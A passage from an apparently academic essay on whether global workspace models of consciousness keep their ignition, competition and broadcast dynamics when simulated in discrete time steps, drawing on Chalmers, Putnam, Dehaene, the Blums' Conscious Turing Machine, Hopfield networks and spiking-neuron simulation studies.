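for every x. In words, updating the full state and then mapping it gives the same result as mapping it first and then updating the coarse state.

Take the single pool of neurons again, with its resting rates of about 0.003, 0.67 and 0.98. Call the pool "ignited" if its rate is above 0.67 and "not ignited" otherwise. Let the interval be five time constants, and let the input during each interval be either zero or 4. Four entries then describe everything that the coarse pool can do:

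| Coarse state now | After an interval with no input | After an interval with an input of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not ignited | Not ignited | Ignited |
| Ignited | Ignited | Ignited |

These entries hold for every starting rate, because the rate cannot cross 0.67 without input, and strong input for five time constants raises it above 0.67 even from zero.

The coarse states follow a rule of their own only if the boundary is in the right place. If it were at 0.4, rates of 0.5 and 0.9 would both count as ignited, but without input a pool starting at 0.5 would fall below the boundary and one starting at 0.9 would stay above it. No rule based only on the coarse states could predict which would happen. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) defines coarse-graining more loosely, as any many-to-one map that groups detailed states which are equivalent for some purpose.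 A boundary at 0.4 would meet that definition. The equation above also requires the groups to follow one another by a rule of their own.

The differential equation can be replaced with r′ = S(10r + I − 6), so that the pool jumps to its target at every update, much as the units of the 1998 Stroop model do. The three resting rates and the boundary stay the same. With an input of 4, a resting pool goes to 0.12, 0.31 and then 0.76, so it ignites at the third update. If the interval is five updates, this pool has the same four-entry table as the continuous one, although it skips nearly all the rates in between.

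But the table covers only some inputs. An input of 4 that lasts half a time constant raises the rate of a resting continuous pool to less than 0.1, and the rate then falls back. The same input would ignite a pool that started at 0.6. Both starting rates count as "not ignited", so the two-state description doesn't determine what a brief input will do unless the pool always has time to settle first. A claim that two systems have the same dynamics at a coarser grain therefore needs to specify the interval and the range of inputs.

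The two-state table captures a threshold and activity that persists after the input ends, but a workspace also needs competition and broadcast. For competition, the coarse states must at least distinguish "nothing ignited", "A ignited" and "B ignited", and the rules must let an ignited A keep B out, as in the simulation of the attentional blink. For broadcast, the coarse state must include the processes that receive the content, and what they do next must depend on whether the content is A or B.

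Broadcast is the hardest of these to define, and Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, defines it in discrete time. Kanai divides a network into a candidate workspace and everything else. Matrix B carries activity into the candidate, A carries it forward one step inside, and C carries it back out. The product CAᵏB then gives the effect the rest of the network has on itself through the candidate, with k steps inside. A candidate with good receivers and good senders scores poorly if no route connects them. Kanai built a four-node workspace into a simulated network of 64 nodes, and the method distinguished it from pure senders, pure receivers and a dense hub.

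Kanai's basic equation is linear, so doubling all the activity at one step doubles all of it at the next, and nothing in such a system can act as a threshold. Ignition would therefore have to come from Kanai's nonlinear extension. Kanai fitted the linear version to recordings from the surface of the cortex in four macaques. Under deep anaesthesia, the overall strength of mediation by the candidate areas went up, while the match between what those areas received and what they could send on went down. A stepwise description can evidently capture organisation in living tissue, but this doesn't establish whether the tissue could do its work in steps.

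### Chalmers on implementing a computation

A mapping on paper doesn't show that a machine has the dynamics in question, since the machine's own states have to cause one another in the right way. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) gives the standard account of this requirement in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. A physical system implements a computation if its states map onto the computation's formal states so that each physical state reliably causes the right next one. This is the condition g(F(x)) = G(g(x)) with causation added. Chalmers also requires that the formal state be a list of components, each with its own region of the physical system. For the 2005 network, the list would include the voltage of every neuron, so an implementation would have to reproduce which neuron affects which.

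Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, whatever they are made of, its *causal topology*. Most properties can be lost in a change that preserves this pattern. Flying is one, since an aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air. Chalmers argues, however, that most mental properties survive such changes, because we define states like belief and perception by what they cause and what causes them. A workspace seems an even clearer case, since the theory defines it by what it selects and what receives the result.

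This is his answer to the complaint that a simulation only describes a process. Although a program is a formal object, the computer running it is a physical system whose circuits and voltages affect one another. The simulation reproduces whatever depends only on causal topology, but not other properties, such as the wetness of a hurricane.

Chalmers's formal states are discrete, and he considers the objection that the mind might depend on something continuous. One could let each component take any real value and still update in steps, or replace the steps with differential equations. He thinks that whether to call the latter computation is largely a question of terminology. But he doubts that either change is necessary, because a discrete process can approximate a continuous one to any precision, and a brain is too noisy to rely on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. The discrete version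 might not do exactly what a given brain did on a given occasion, but it would do something the brain could have done with slightly different noise.

This argument is persuasive for ignition, because a small error in the pool's rate changes the outcome only if the rate is already close to the boundary. But the argument is about brains as we know them, and Chalmers says that evidence could overturn it. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he calls it "plausible but not obvious" that a discrete framework can capture the causal organisation on which minds depend.

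Chalmers (1995) extends his view from behaviour to experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to their inputs exactly as the neurons did. The final system is made of silicon but has the same causal topology. If it has no experience, then the person's experience must have faded or vanished during the replacement while they went on describing vivid colours, which Chalmers finds very implausible. If it instead has different experiences, then two systems in the series must experience different things, say red in one and blue in the other, even though they differ in less than a tenth of their parts. Chalmers then imagines installing the silicon version of the differing circuit next to the neural one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make red and blue alternate,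 yet the person could never notice, because nothing else in the processing would change.

A critic can reply that the chips produce the same reports by design, whatever happens to experience, so the lack of complaint is no evidence that experience has stayed the same. Chalmers finds it too strange to accept that experience could change from red to blue without affecting anything a person thinks or does, but people's intuitions differ on this.

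The argument also assumes that step-by-step timing can preserve the required organisation, which is the point in dispute. A chip that updates every tenth of a millisecond may send a spike up to a tenth of a millisecond late. The argument applies only if ignition tolerates that delay, because otherwise the organisation is lost and the chip is not equivalent to the neuron. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the required organisation. Someone who believes that ignition needs continuous time could therefore accept the whole argument and still deny that step-by-step updates are enough.

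### Mappings that come too cheaply

The main objection is that mappings are easy to find. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, meaning any machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. Between 12:00 and 12:07, for example, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can label all the states it passes through in the odd minutes "ignited" and all those in the even minutes "not ignited", so that the rock switches between the two for seven minutes. If such a mapping were enough, every rock would have the dynamics of a workspace.

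Chalmers replies that an implementation has to match the computation in what *would* happen as well as in what does. A slight change in the weather would have sent the rock into states that have no label. The labels also don't cover transitions that did not occur in those seven minutes. The table for the pool of neurons meets this requirement, because it gives the result of an input of 4 whether or not anyone applies one.

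Chalmers then strengthens the objection himself. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it meets even the stricter condition for implementing every automaton that takes no input. Most physical systems probably contain something like a clock and a dial. The argument is harder to make for automata that take inputs, but it still works if the system records everything it has received. By this standard, a device that always prints zero, with a recorder and a dial attached, would implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime before printing zero.

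The trick fails because the state must have separate parts. To fake the right interactions among three components, each component would have to store the previous states of all three, so the system would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No physical system could grow that much, so any real system that passes the test must have the right sort of structure.

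Chalmers acknowledges two gaps in this reply. First, such gigantic false implementations are still logically possible, and he would like a further condition to exclude them, perhaps that a single uniform mechanism underlie each transition. Second, ordinary computers often move a stored value from one place in memory to another, so a simulated neuron may have no region of its own. Chalmers suggests that the machine implements a more complicated computation that does have fixed regions, and that a purely mathematical relation connects this computation to the simulated network. This is a reasonable repair, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that the units of a workspace must themselves push one another into ignition.

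In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues for a weaker form of Putnam's point, that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. If experience depends on what happens in a system, it would be odd for it to depend also on what would have happened. Chalmers mentions a related worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, that cutting a connection in an idle part of a system changes what the system would do but seems unlikely to change what it feels.

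The worry may be serious for consciousness, but it is much less serious for a workspace, because having a workspace is largely a matter of what would happen under different conditions. Having a threshold means that a weaker stimulus would have failed to trigger ignition, and a content is available to a process only if the process could use it. A film of an ignition records the activity, but it has no threshold and makes no content available to any process.

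### What workspace theorists commit themselves to

In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed a computational definition of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache restate its two conditions in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). "Global availability", or C1, is the capacity to select a piece of information for deeper and more flexible processing. "Self-monitoring", or C2, is the capacity to gather information about oneself and use it in reasoning. Neither condition, as they restate it, mentions neurons or time. They add that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, and that machines could therefore mimic it.

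Dehaene and Naccache come closest to addressing implementation when they compare brains with a language model. The theory predicts that a brain's workspace has dedicated neurons with long axons, whereas the model has no dedicated units and spreads the corresponding contents over units that also have other functions. They call such details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing. Their remark is about types of cell, so extending it to continuous time is an inference, though the 2017 definition makes it a natural one.

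They are stricter about the form of the dynamics. They want tests of whether contents enter the workspace in an all-or-none way, and they regard the model's near lack of self-sustaining recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain. They also describe human symbolic thought as all-or-none behaviour in a continuous neural system. All of this fits the coarse-graining view that the pattern matters regardless of the medium.

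It is less clear whether ignition is part of the definition. Dehaene and Naccache call it a signature of conscious access, so a machine might have global availability without ignition, just as someone can have an infection without a fever. But they also say that a content's presence in the workspace should be all-or-nothing, because contents compete for limited room. If ignition is only how brains achieve this, a machine that achieved it another way would meet their conditions.

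Chandaria and colleagues describe disagreements of this kind as disputes about the *critical level*, the coarsest description of a system that still retains everything relevant to consciousness. Computational functionalists, who think the right computations are sufficient for consciousness, take this to be the level of the algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues also construct a second version of workspace theory, in which the critical level is the physical system's causal structure. In that version, two machines running the same workspace program on different hardware could differ in consciousness.

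### Whether the difference could ever show

Ulysse Klatzmann, who led the 2025 simulation of macaque cortex, and Adrien Doerig argue in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that even if brains differ from computers in having continuous dynamics, someone still has to show that the difference matters for consciousness. They think only some versions of biological naturalism allow anyone to show this.

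In the view that Klatzmann and Doerig call Type A, biology gives a system no special ability to process information, but only biological systems are conscious. An electrical circuit and a set of water pipes can both compute the logical function AND, but according to Type A, the difference in material could determine whether there is any experience. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support this view. If surgeons replaced a region of a patient's brain with a chip that processed information in the same way, the patient would say the same things and pass the same tests as before. Every measure of consciousness ultimately relies on reports and other behaviour, so nothing could reveal that experience had gone. They mention a real case that comes close, in which researchers stimulated a blind patient's visual cortex through implanted electrodes and the patient reported seeing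 simple shapes or lights. A defender of Type A would have to keep doubting such reports, however reliable they were.

Type B holds that biology matters because it makes possible some kind of processing that nothing else can do. This can be tested, but a defender has to establish both that the processing is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig think that existing proposals establish one at most. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way single neurons combine signals in their dendrites, the branches that receive input, but no one has shown that a machine could not do the same. For continuous dynamics, they want a prediction of the form "when this feature is absent, there is no consciousness". (They also have a reply to the argument from chaos, which belongs with the question of precision.)

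The claim that ignition needs continuous time could mean two things. It could mean that a clocked system would lack experience even if it selected, sustained and shared contents just as a brain does, in which case no report could confirm the claim. Or it could mean that ignition would fail if the steps became too long, and researchers could look for that failure.

Biological naturalists have several answers. Many of them already hold a Type B view, as Klatzmann and Doerig acknowledge, and regard the argument as a demand for more experiments. A defender of Type A can point out that a claim may be true even if nobody can test it, which Klatzmann and Doerig also grant. The patient's reports cannot show that experience has gone, but they can show that it remains only if we assume that reports mean the same thing when a chip helps to produce them. We trust other people's reports partly because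 their brains work like ours, and each replacement weakens that reason. This last answer seems to me the best, although it supports only doubt about whether the patient still has experience, not the conclusion that experience has gone.

The naturalists can also object, as Chandaria and colleagues (including Seth) warn, that a process that runs on several kinds of hardware may not run on every kind. Chandaria and colleagues add that the conditions for consciousness may be spread over several levels of description, or depend on relations between levels. If so, no single coarse description would capture them. Klatzmann and Doerig would ask for evidence that this is true of brains. They would not count the fact that every known conscious system is biological, because every known conscious system also lives on Earth, and that doesn't show that consciousness requires living on Earth.

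### A workspace with a clock

The theoretical computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum built time steps into the definition of a workspace. *Viewpoint* (2023) presents their Conscious Turing Machine as a mathematical version of a modified workspace theory. Despite the name, it is not a standard Turing machine. It has a large set of specialised processors, which make up its long-term memory, and a short-term memory that serves as the workspace. An "Up-Tree" leads from the processors to the short-term memory, and a "Down-Tree" leads back. Processors can also form direct links with one another.

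Information travels in packets called chunks. According to *Digging into CTM's consciousness* (2025), a chunk contains the address of the processor that made it, the time, the content, and three numbers used in the competition: weight, intensity and mood. The short-term memory holds exactly one chunk.

At every clock tick, every processor submits a chunk to the Up-Tree. Chunks compete in pairs, and the winner of each pair moves up a level. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) specifies that in a tree with h levels, the winner among the chunks submitted at time t reaches short-term memory at t + h, and all processors receive it at t + h + 1. A new competition starts at every tick, so a new winner also arrives at every tick. In this machine, conscious awareness is the processors' reception of the broadcast chunk.

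*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) calculates that the competition takes 2.4 seconds with 2²⁴ processors (about 17 million) and ticks of a tenth of a second. If eight chunks meet at each point instead of two, it takes 0.8 seconds, which the paper describes as closer to the brain. That is still about three times as long as ignition takes to appear in recordings from people, but the tick length can be chosen freely, and 30-millisecond ticks would cut the time to 240 milliseconds.

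Chance decides each match, but a chunk's position in the tree doesn't affect its odds of winning overall. Suppose, for example, that only intensity counts and that each side of a match wins with probability proportional to the total intensity of the chunks below it in the tree. If four chunks have intensities of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the strongest wins its first match with probability 5/6 and the final with probability 6/8. Its overall probability of winning is therefore 5/8, which is its share of the total intensity.

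This competition and the single slot take the place of ignition. Entry is all-or-none because the slot holds only whole chunks. But there is no threshold, because some chunk wins at every tick even if all of them are weak. The tree doesn't amplify a chunk on its way up, and the next winner replaces it in the slot. A processor could sustain a content by resubmitting it after each broadcast, but each round trip takes h + 1 ticks, or 2.5 seconds with the binary tree.

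The machine therefore has competition and broadcast by design, but any threshold or persistence would have to come from its processors. If each processor raised the intensity of whatever it had just received, steeply at first and then levelling off, the loop through the two trees would contain the same kind of feedback as the pool of neurons. With strong enough feedback, content that passed a certain intensity could keep winning the competition at each tick, even after its source stopped sending it.

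## What changes when a workspace model is run in time steps

Whether steps preserve the dynamics of ignition is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take the single self-exciting pool again, now with a feedback weight of 8 and a threshold of 4, which make it symmetrical about a rate of 0.5:

τ dr/dt = −r + S(8r − 4 + I)

S is the same function as before, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Over a short time Δt, the rate changes by roughly Δt × dr/dt. If h stands for the step size Δt/τ, the equation becomes a rule for getting from one step to the next:

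r_new = r + h(−r + S(8r − 4 + I))

Numerical analysts call this the forward Euler method. It can be written as r_new = (1 − h)r + h S(8r − 4 + I), so the new rate is a weighted average of the present rate and the target. Each step closes a tenth of the gap between them when h = 0.1 and the whole gap when h = 1.

### One pool at different step sizes

The rate stops changing when r = S(8r − 4 + I). This condition does not include the step size h, so the resting states are the same for every h. Without input, they are about 0.021, 0.5 and 0.979.

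Their stability does depend on h. Near 0.5, the target moves twice as far as the rate, so each step multiplies a small distance from 0.5 by 1 + h. This factor is above 1 for every h, so the pool always moves away from the boundary at 0.5. Near the outer two states, the target moves only about 0.17 times as far as the rate, so each step multiplies a small distance by 1 − 0.83h. The distance shrinks when this factor is between −1 and 1, which holds for h up to about 2.4.

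Up to h = 1, the basins are also the same as those of the differential equation. Both parts of the weighted average rise with r, so if two pools start at different rates, the higher one stays higher after every step. A pool at 0.5 stays there, so a pool that starts below 0.5 can never jump past it.

Running the model in time steps reproduces its timing less accurately. Suppose a pool at rest receives an input of 4 for a limited time. It ignites if its rate has passed 0.5 when the input ends. The table gives the shortest input that ignites the pool, along with three measures of how fast the pool's rate changes near a resting state.

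| | Continuous time | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest input that ignites the pool | 0.82τ | 0.9τ | 1.0τ | 1.0τ |
| Time for a small distance from threshold to grow 20-fold | 3.0τ | 3.1τ | 3.7τ | 4.3τ |
| Growth of that distance in one τ | 2.72-fold | 2.59-fold | 2.25-fold | 2-fold |
| Share of a small distance from the ignited state left after one τ | 43% | 42% | 34% | 17% |

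The differences in the first row come mostly from rounding. At h = 0.1, an input can last 0.8τ or 0.9τ but nothing in between, and the rate reaches 0.489 with the shorter input and 0.538 with the longer one. At h = 1, a single update takes the pool from 0.021 to 0.542. Rounding still matters if the claim is about thresholds. An input of 0.85τ ignites the continuous pool, but at h = 0.5 a modeller has to shorten it to 0.5τ or lengthen it to 1.0τ, and whether the pool ignites depends on that choice.

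The second row describes an ignition that only just succeeds. For example, a stimulus might leave a pool at 0.501, just above threshold, when the pool has to reach 0.52 before anything else can respond to it. In continuous time, the pool's distance from threshold grows by a factor of e^(t/τ), which is 20 when t is 3.0τ. In discrete time, the distance grows by a factor of 1 + h per step, so 20-fold growth takes ln 20/ln(1 + h) steps. (The times in the table allow fractions of a step, and the estimate ignores the curvature of S.) Coarse steps therefore delay the ignitions that only just succeed.

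No single rescaling of time corrects both the growth rate near threshold and the speed of settling into the ignited state. Counting each step at h = 1 as about 0.7τ would restore the right growth rate, but the stepped pool already settles too fast (last row), and this change would make that error worse. At h = 0.1, both errors are under 5%.

Above h = 1, the pool behaves less and less like the differential equation. From about h = 1.2, it overshoots its resting state and approaches it from alternating sides. From about 1.6, some starting rates lead to a negative firing rate, which neurons cannot have. Beyond 2.4, the outer states are no longer stable. At h = 2.5, a pool that starts near its low state eventually alternates between about 0.14 and −0.08, which never happens in the differential equation.

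### Two pools that compete

A workspace also has to select one content over another. Consider two pools that inhibit each other and have no input from outside:

τ dr₁/dt = −r₁ + S(4 − 8r₂)
τ dr₂/dt = −r₂ + S(4 − 8r₁)

The attractors are the two states in which one pool is at 0.979 and the other at 0.021. The pools can also tie, with both at 0.5. In continuous time, whichever pool starts ahead stays ahead and wins, however small its lead. Pools that start exactly equal settle at the tie, though any noise would break it.

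When both pools start at 0.1 and update together at h = 1, neither inhibits the other much at first, so both jump to 0.96. Each then strongly inhibits the other, and both drop to 0.02. They keep alternating forever between both low and both high.

At h = 1, the pools switch for ever whenever they start on the same side of 0.5, even if their starting values differ, as with 0.1 and 0.4. If both can start anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens from half of all starting points. In the continuous system, one pool wins from each of these points unless the two start exactly equal.

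The cycle does not exist when the step size h is below 2/3. For two equal pools, each step multiplies a small distance from the tie by 1 − 3h, which is above −1 only if h is below 2/3. Below that value, equal pools settle at the tie and unequal pools produce a winner. When h is between 2/3 and about 0.77, the cycle exists, but only exactly equal pools stay in it, because any imbalance grows until one pool wins. Above about 0.77, the cycle is an attractor that unequal pools can also end up in.

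Updating the pools one at a time also prevents the cycle, even at h = 1, but can produce the wrong winner. Suppose the pools start at 0.3 and 0.4 and the first pool is updated first. It receives only moderate inhibition and jumps to 0.69, which pushes the second pool down to 0.18. The first pool wins because it was updated first, although the second would have won in continuous time.

A better remedy is to change the wiring so that each pool excites itself as well as inhibiting its rival, with a target of S(4 × own rate − 4 × other's rate). The attractors and the tie stay the same. At h = 1, the two rates add up to 1 after the first update, and each pool then follows the same rule as the single pool. The pool that starts ahead always wins. With this S and the tie at 0.5, equal pools switch for ever at h = 1 only if the inhibition weight exceeds the self-excitation weight by more than 4. The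 workspace theorists' account of ignition already requires neurons that excite one another, so a stepwise workspace has some natural protection against this failure. The 1998 Stroop model, for example, always settled.

Instead of using the Euler rule, a program can hold the target fixed during a step and solve the rest of the equation exactly. The pool then closes a fraction 1 − e^(−h) of the gap, which is 63% for a step as long as τ. This exact treatment of the leak prevents the erroneous cycling in the original pair of pools, because 63% is just under two thirds. But it enlarges the error in how fast a small lead grows. The lead now grows only 1.63-fold in that step, even slower than the 2-fold growth under the Euler rule.

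### Updating order in Hopfield networks

The two-pool cycle is a small case of a long-known behavior of Hopfield networks. In these networks, which John Hopfield described in 1982, memories are attractors. Each unit is either +1 or −1, no unit acts on itself, and the coupling J_ij from unit j to unit i equals the coupling from i to j. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) goes through the proof that such a network settles if its units update one at a time. The proof uses H_i, the total input to unit i less its threshold θ_i, and an "energy" for the whole network.

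E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ θ_i s_i

where s_i is the state of unit i and the first sum runs over all pairs of different units, counting each pair twice. If only unit i changes, from s_i to s_i′, the energy changes by −(s_i′ − s_i)H_i. A unit switches only when its state has the opposite sign to H_i, so every switch lowers the energy, by 2|H_i|. There are finitely many states, and the network has to stop at one from which no single switch goes lower.

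The proof fails if several units switch at once, because each responds to an input that the others are changing. For example, two units with no thresholds and a coupling of −1 have energy s₁s₂. If both are at +1, each receives an input of −1, so updating them together takes both to −1 and then, on the next update, back to +1. The energy stays at its maximum of +1. If one updates first, the energy drops to −1 and the pair is stable.

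Hopfield showed in 1984 that a continuous-time network of graded units also has an energy that keeps falling. This result applies to the two pools because they inhibit each other equally strongly, and it explains why they cannot cycle when run as differential equations. Dehghani notes that no such energy exists in general when the couplings are asymmetric. Connections in the brain and in the 2005 workspace model are asymmetric, so the theorem does not guarantee that either will settle, in time steps or in continuous time. According to the tutorial *Learning About Learning* (2026), simultaneous updating can produce two-step cycles when the couplings are symmetric, and four-step cycles when each coupling is the negative of the one in the other direction.

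*Accelerating Hopfield Network Dynamics* (Goemaere, Deleu and Demeester, 2023) explains why the cycle takes two steps in networks arranged in layers, where each layer connects only to its neighbours. When all layers update together at h = 1, the even layers at one step depend only on the odd layers at the step before. The network therefore runs two separate computations, which use the same units at alternate steps. In the pair of pools, one computation consists of pool 1 at even steps and pool 2 at odd steps, and the other consists of pool 2 at even steps and pool 1 at odd steps. When the pools switch forever, pool 2 has won in the first computation and pool 1 has won in the second.

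Goemaere and colleagues recommend updating all the odd layers and then all the even ones, which guarantees that the network settles and saves time. In one type of seven-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits, this cut the average number of rounds needed to settle from 67 to 32, and accuracy barely changed (95.6% against 95.5%). A second type was unstable at full steps during training, so they ran it at h = 0.5. They point out that only the final state matters in a Hopfield network. That is true of recalling a digit, but in a workspace the route to the final state matters more, because a content that ignites late may lose to another or become available too late for the process that needed it.

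Updating all parts of a network together sometimes works better than updating them one at a time. *Finite-size scaling of hetero-associative retrieval in continuous-signal-driven Ising spin systems* (2026) describes a three-layer network in which a clear cue in one layer has to retrieve the matching patterns in the other two. If the layer with the cue updates first, it takes in noise from the other layers and loses the cue before they have received it. If all three update together, the other layers receive the cue, although at very low noise this also leads to two-step cycles. The same trade-off would apply to a workspace that has to pass a content from one module to several others.

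The order in which units update usually has only a limited effect on a network's behaviour. *An Extensive Study of Two-Node McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2024) compared simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating in the smallest possible networks, which have two on-off units. The two methods led to different long-run behaviour for 10 of 39 wiring rules in one variant of the model, and for as few as 1 of 39 in others. Most of the differences were the loss of a two-step cycle or a change in a cycle's length. In large networks, update order probably matters more when the network stores many memories. *Efficient event-driven retrieval in high-capacity kernel Hopfield networks* (2026) identifies heavy storage as the condition in which simultaneous updating is most likely to oscillate.

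A model can also avoid both a shared clock and a fixed order. *Learning About Learning* mentions hardware in which each unit updates at random, with a constant probability per unit of time, independently of the others. The units still change in sudden jumps, but the jumps can happen at any moment.

### When small steps are guaranteed to work

The pool calculations concern one equation, but mathematicians have proved more general results. *Feedback Integrators* (2016) uses a theorem about any bounded attractor to which nearby states reliably return. The theorem applies when a program approximates the differential equation using a standard one-step method, of which Euler's is the simplest, with a fixed step size. If the step is small enough, the stepped system has its own attractor, which surrounds the original one and shrinks onto it as the step goes to zero.

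*Strong Lyapunov functions for rough systems* (2025) extends results of this kind to equations with irregular random forcing. It requires dissipation, which keeps the state bounded, and a limit on how sharply the rate of change can vary from one state to another. The pool equation meets the first condition because the leak always dominates at high rates. It meets the second because S has a maximum slope, so the right-hand side changes at most in proportion to the change in r. For small steps, the numerical attractor then lies close to the continuous one. This rules out numerical attracting states far from the continuous attractor, but does not by itself ensure that every part of the continuous attractor has a numerical counterpart.

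Equations without such a limit are more troublesome, because a single Euler step can overshoot enormously. *Taming discrete rough paths via strong Lyapunov functions* (2026) analyses a modified rule for them:

z_new = z + f(z)Δ/(1 + M‖f(z)‖Δ)

Here Δ is the step, f(z) the rate of change, ‖f(z)‖ its size and M a positive constant. The state never moves by more than 1/M in one step, however large f becomes. The analysis proves that this stepped system has an attractor inside a bounded region. But the modified rule slows the fastest changes, so a workspace modeller who used it would have to check that it did not slow ignition.

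All these results depend on the step being small enough, and the limit has to be worked out for each model. *Invariance Preserving Discretization Methods of Dynamical Systems* (2016) studies such limits for a related question, whether the stepped system also stays inside a region that the continuous system never leaves. For the pool, rates that start between 0 and 1 stay there for h up to about 1.6. The limit differs between properties, and was 2.4 for stable resting states and 2/3 for competition between the original pair of pools.

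A more accurate method does not always help. The Euler rule has exactly the same resting states as the equation, but *Discrete and continuous fractional persistence problems* (2016) notes that second-order Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the rate of change twice per step, can add "ghost" resting states of their own. Large steps can also create new behaviour. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) reproduces an example from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who studied what happens to a simple pair of equations as the steps get longer:

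x_new = (1 + aτ)x − τxy
y_new = (1 − τ)y + τx²

In this example, τ is the step size. With τ = 1.5 and a = 0.36, some starting points lead to one of two symmetrical attractors and others diverge to infinity. The original equations have stable resting states at x = ±0.6, y = 0.36. At this step size, a small disturbance from those points grows by about 6% per step, so they are no longer stable and cannot be the stepped system's attractors.

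### Spikes on a time grid

The pool equation is smooth, but neurons in the more detailed workspace models fire and reset abruptly, and the theorems for smooth equations do not cover these jumps. *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks* (Shelley and Tao, 2001) shows how the resets introduce error. If a neuron fires 0.3 milliseconds into a 1-millisecond step, a simple program detects the spike and resets the voltage only at the end of the step. The neuron then loses the 0.7 milliseconds in which its voltage should already have been rising towards the next spike. This error is proportional to the step size, and it limits any method that resets this way to the accuracy of Euler's method, however precisely the program calculates the voltage between spikes.

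In a simulated ring of 128 neurons, Shelley and Tao found that standard second-order and fourth-order methods did no better than a first-order one. They then estimated when each spike occurred within the time step and corrected the voltage after it. With this correction, a fourth-order method gave six-digit accuracy with steps of 0.5 milliseconds. For the same accuracy, a second-order method needed steps of 0.01 milliseconds, and a first-order method needed steps of a millionth of a millisecond. Few questions about a workspace require six-digit accuracy, but the comparison shows how much a simulation's accuracy depends on how the program handles spikes.

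Timing errors also accumulate across neurons. If a program records spikes only at whole milliseconds, two neurons that fire 0.4 milliseconds apart may be given the same spike time. Their signals then reach other neurons together, which makes those neurons more likely to fire together. Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, found that standard methods need very small steps to reproduce the synchrony of large networks. This matters for the 2005 workspace model, in which firing rates and synchrony rise together during ignition.

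In *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) measured the effect in 128 simulated neurons that all excited one another. Their index of synchrony runs from 0, when the neurons' voltages vary independently, to 1, when they vary identically. The program had to place each spike to within 0.01 milliseconds to get this index right to within about 1%. When spikes could occur only at the time steps, the index was clearly wrong even with steps of about 0.03 milliseconds.

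But Morrison and colleagues also found a way to avoid the problem without using smaller steps. Their program updates every neuron at fixed intervals and records each spike's estimated time within the interval. Steps of 0.25 milliseconds then reproduced the synchrony accurately. Since the program still works entirely in steps, the errors came from discarding information about when the spikes occurred, not from stepwise updating itself. *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, part of the documentation for the widely used simulator NEST, demonstrates both remedies on a network of the same kind.

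*Reproducing Polychronization* gives a warning more relevant to workspace theory. It re-examines a well-known network created by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. He had found thousands of "polychronous groups" in the network, sets of neurons that fire in a fixed pattern because of the different delays between them, and had linked them to attention and consciousness. His program used steps of 1 millisecond, about ten times the usual length, and simulated voltages often reached a physically absurd 1,000 millivolts. The researchers first reproduced his program exactly, then compared it with two other versions. One calculated voltages every 0.1 milliseconds but still allowed spikes only at whole milliseconds, and the other used 0.1-millisecond steps for both.

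| | 1 ms for voltages and spikes | 0.1 ms for voltages, 1 ms for spikes | 0.1 ms for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per neuron per second | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Main rhythm (cycles per second) | about 40 | about 27 | about 25 |
| Variance of spike counts divided by their mean | 12.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| Polychronous groups found | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

The average firing rates hardly differ, so they don't reveal the effect of the step size. The faster rhythm disappears with better voltage calculations, and most of the groups disappear once spikes can fall between whole milliseconds. The third row, which measures how much the neurons fire together, exaggerates the difference because the researchers counted spikes in half-millisecond windows. When spikes can occur only once per millisecond, every second window is empty. The finest version also needed stronger connections so that a briefer pulse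 of current would have the same effect. Even so, the drop from 4,300 groups to 151 is too large for these details to explain, and the researchers attribute the extra groups to the coarse timing of spikes and delays.

The researchers also found that the network could end up in either of two states, with a rhythm of about 60 or about 40 cycles per second. The exact copy reached the faster state in 87 of 100 runs. A version with the same 1-millisecond steps, but with more standard calculations and its own random wiring and input, reached it in only 14 of 100. A program can evidently reproduce both of a network's long-run states without reproducing how often the network reaches each. The researchers did not trace the cause of the difference.

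The step size of the 2005 workspace simulation was never published, but its main rhythm probably has a sound basis. Dehaene and Changeux trace it to a loop through the thalamus and the layers of a cortical column, which takes about 25 milliseconds to complete and so favours some 40 cycles per second. They also gave the neurons slightly different membrane properties to avoid "artificial digital reproducibility". The timing of individual spikes is less certain. Transmission delays varied between connections by about 10%. If the program had used 1-millisecond steps and rounded the delays, about nine in ten of the connections whose delays averaged 3 milliseconds would have had a delay of exactly 3, which would have removed most of the variation. Noise may make such rounding less harmful. According to *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks*, random variation in the voltages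 and in the reset removes the artificial synchrony that a time grid creates in a related class of models.

### What a builder has to check

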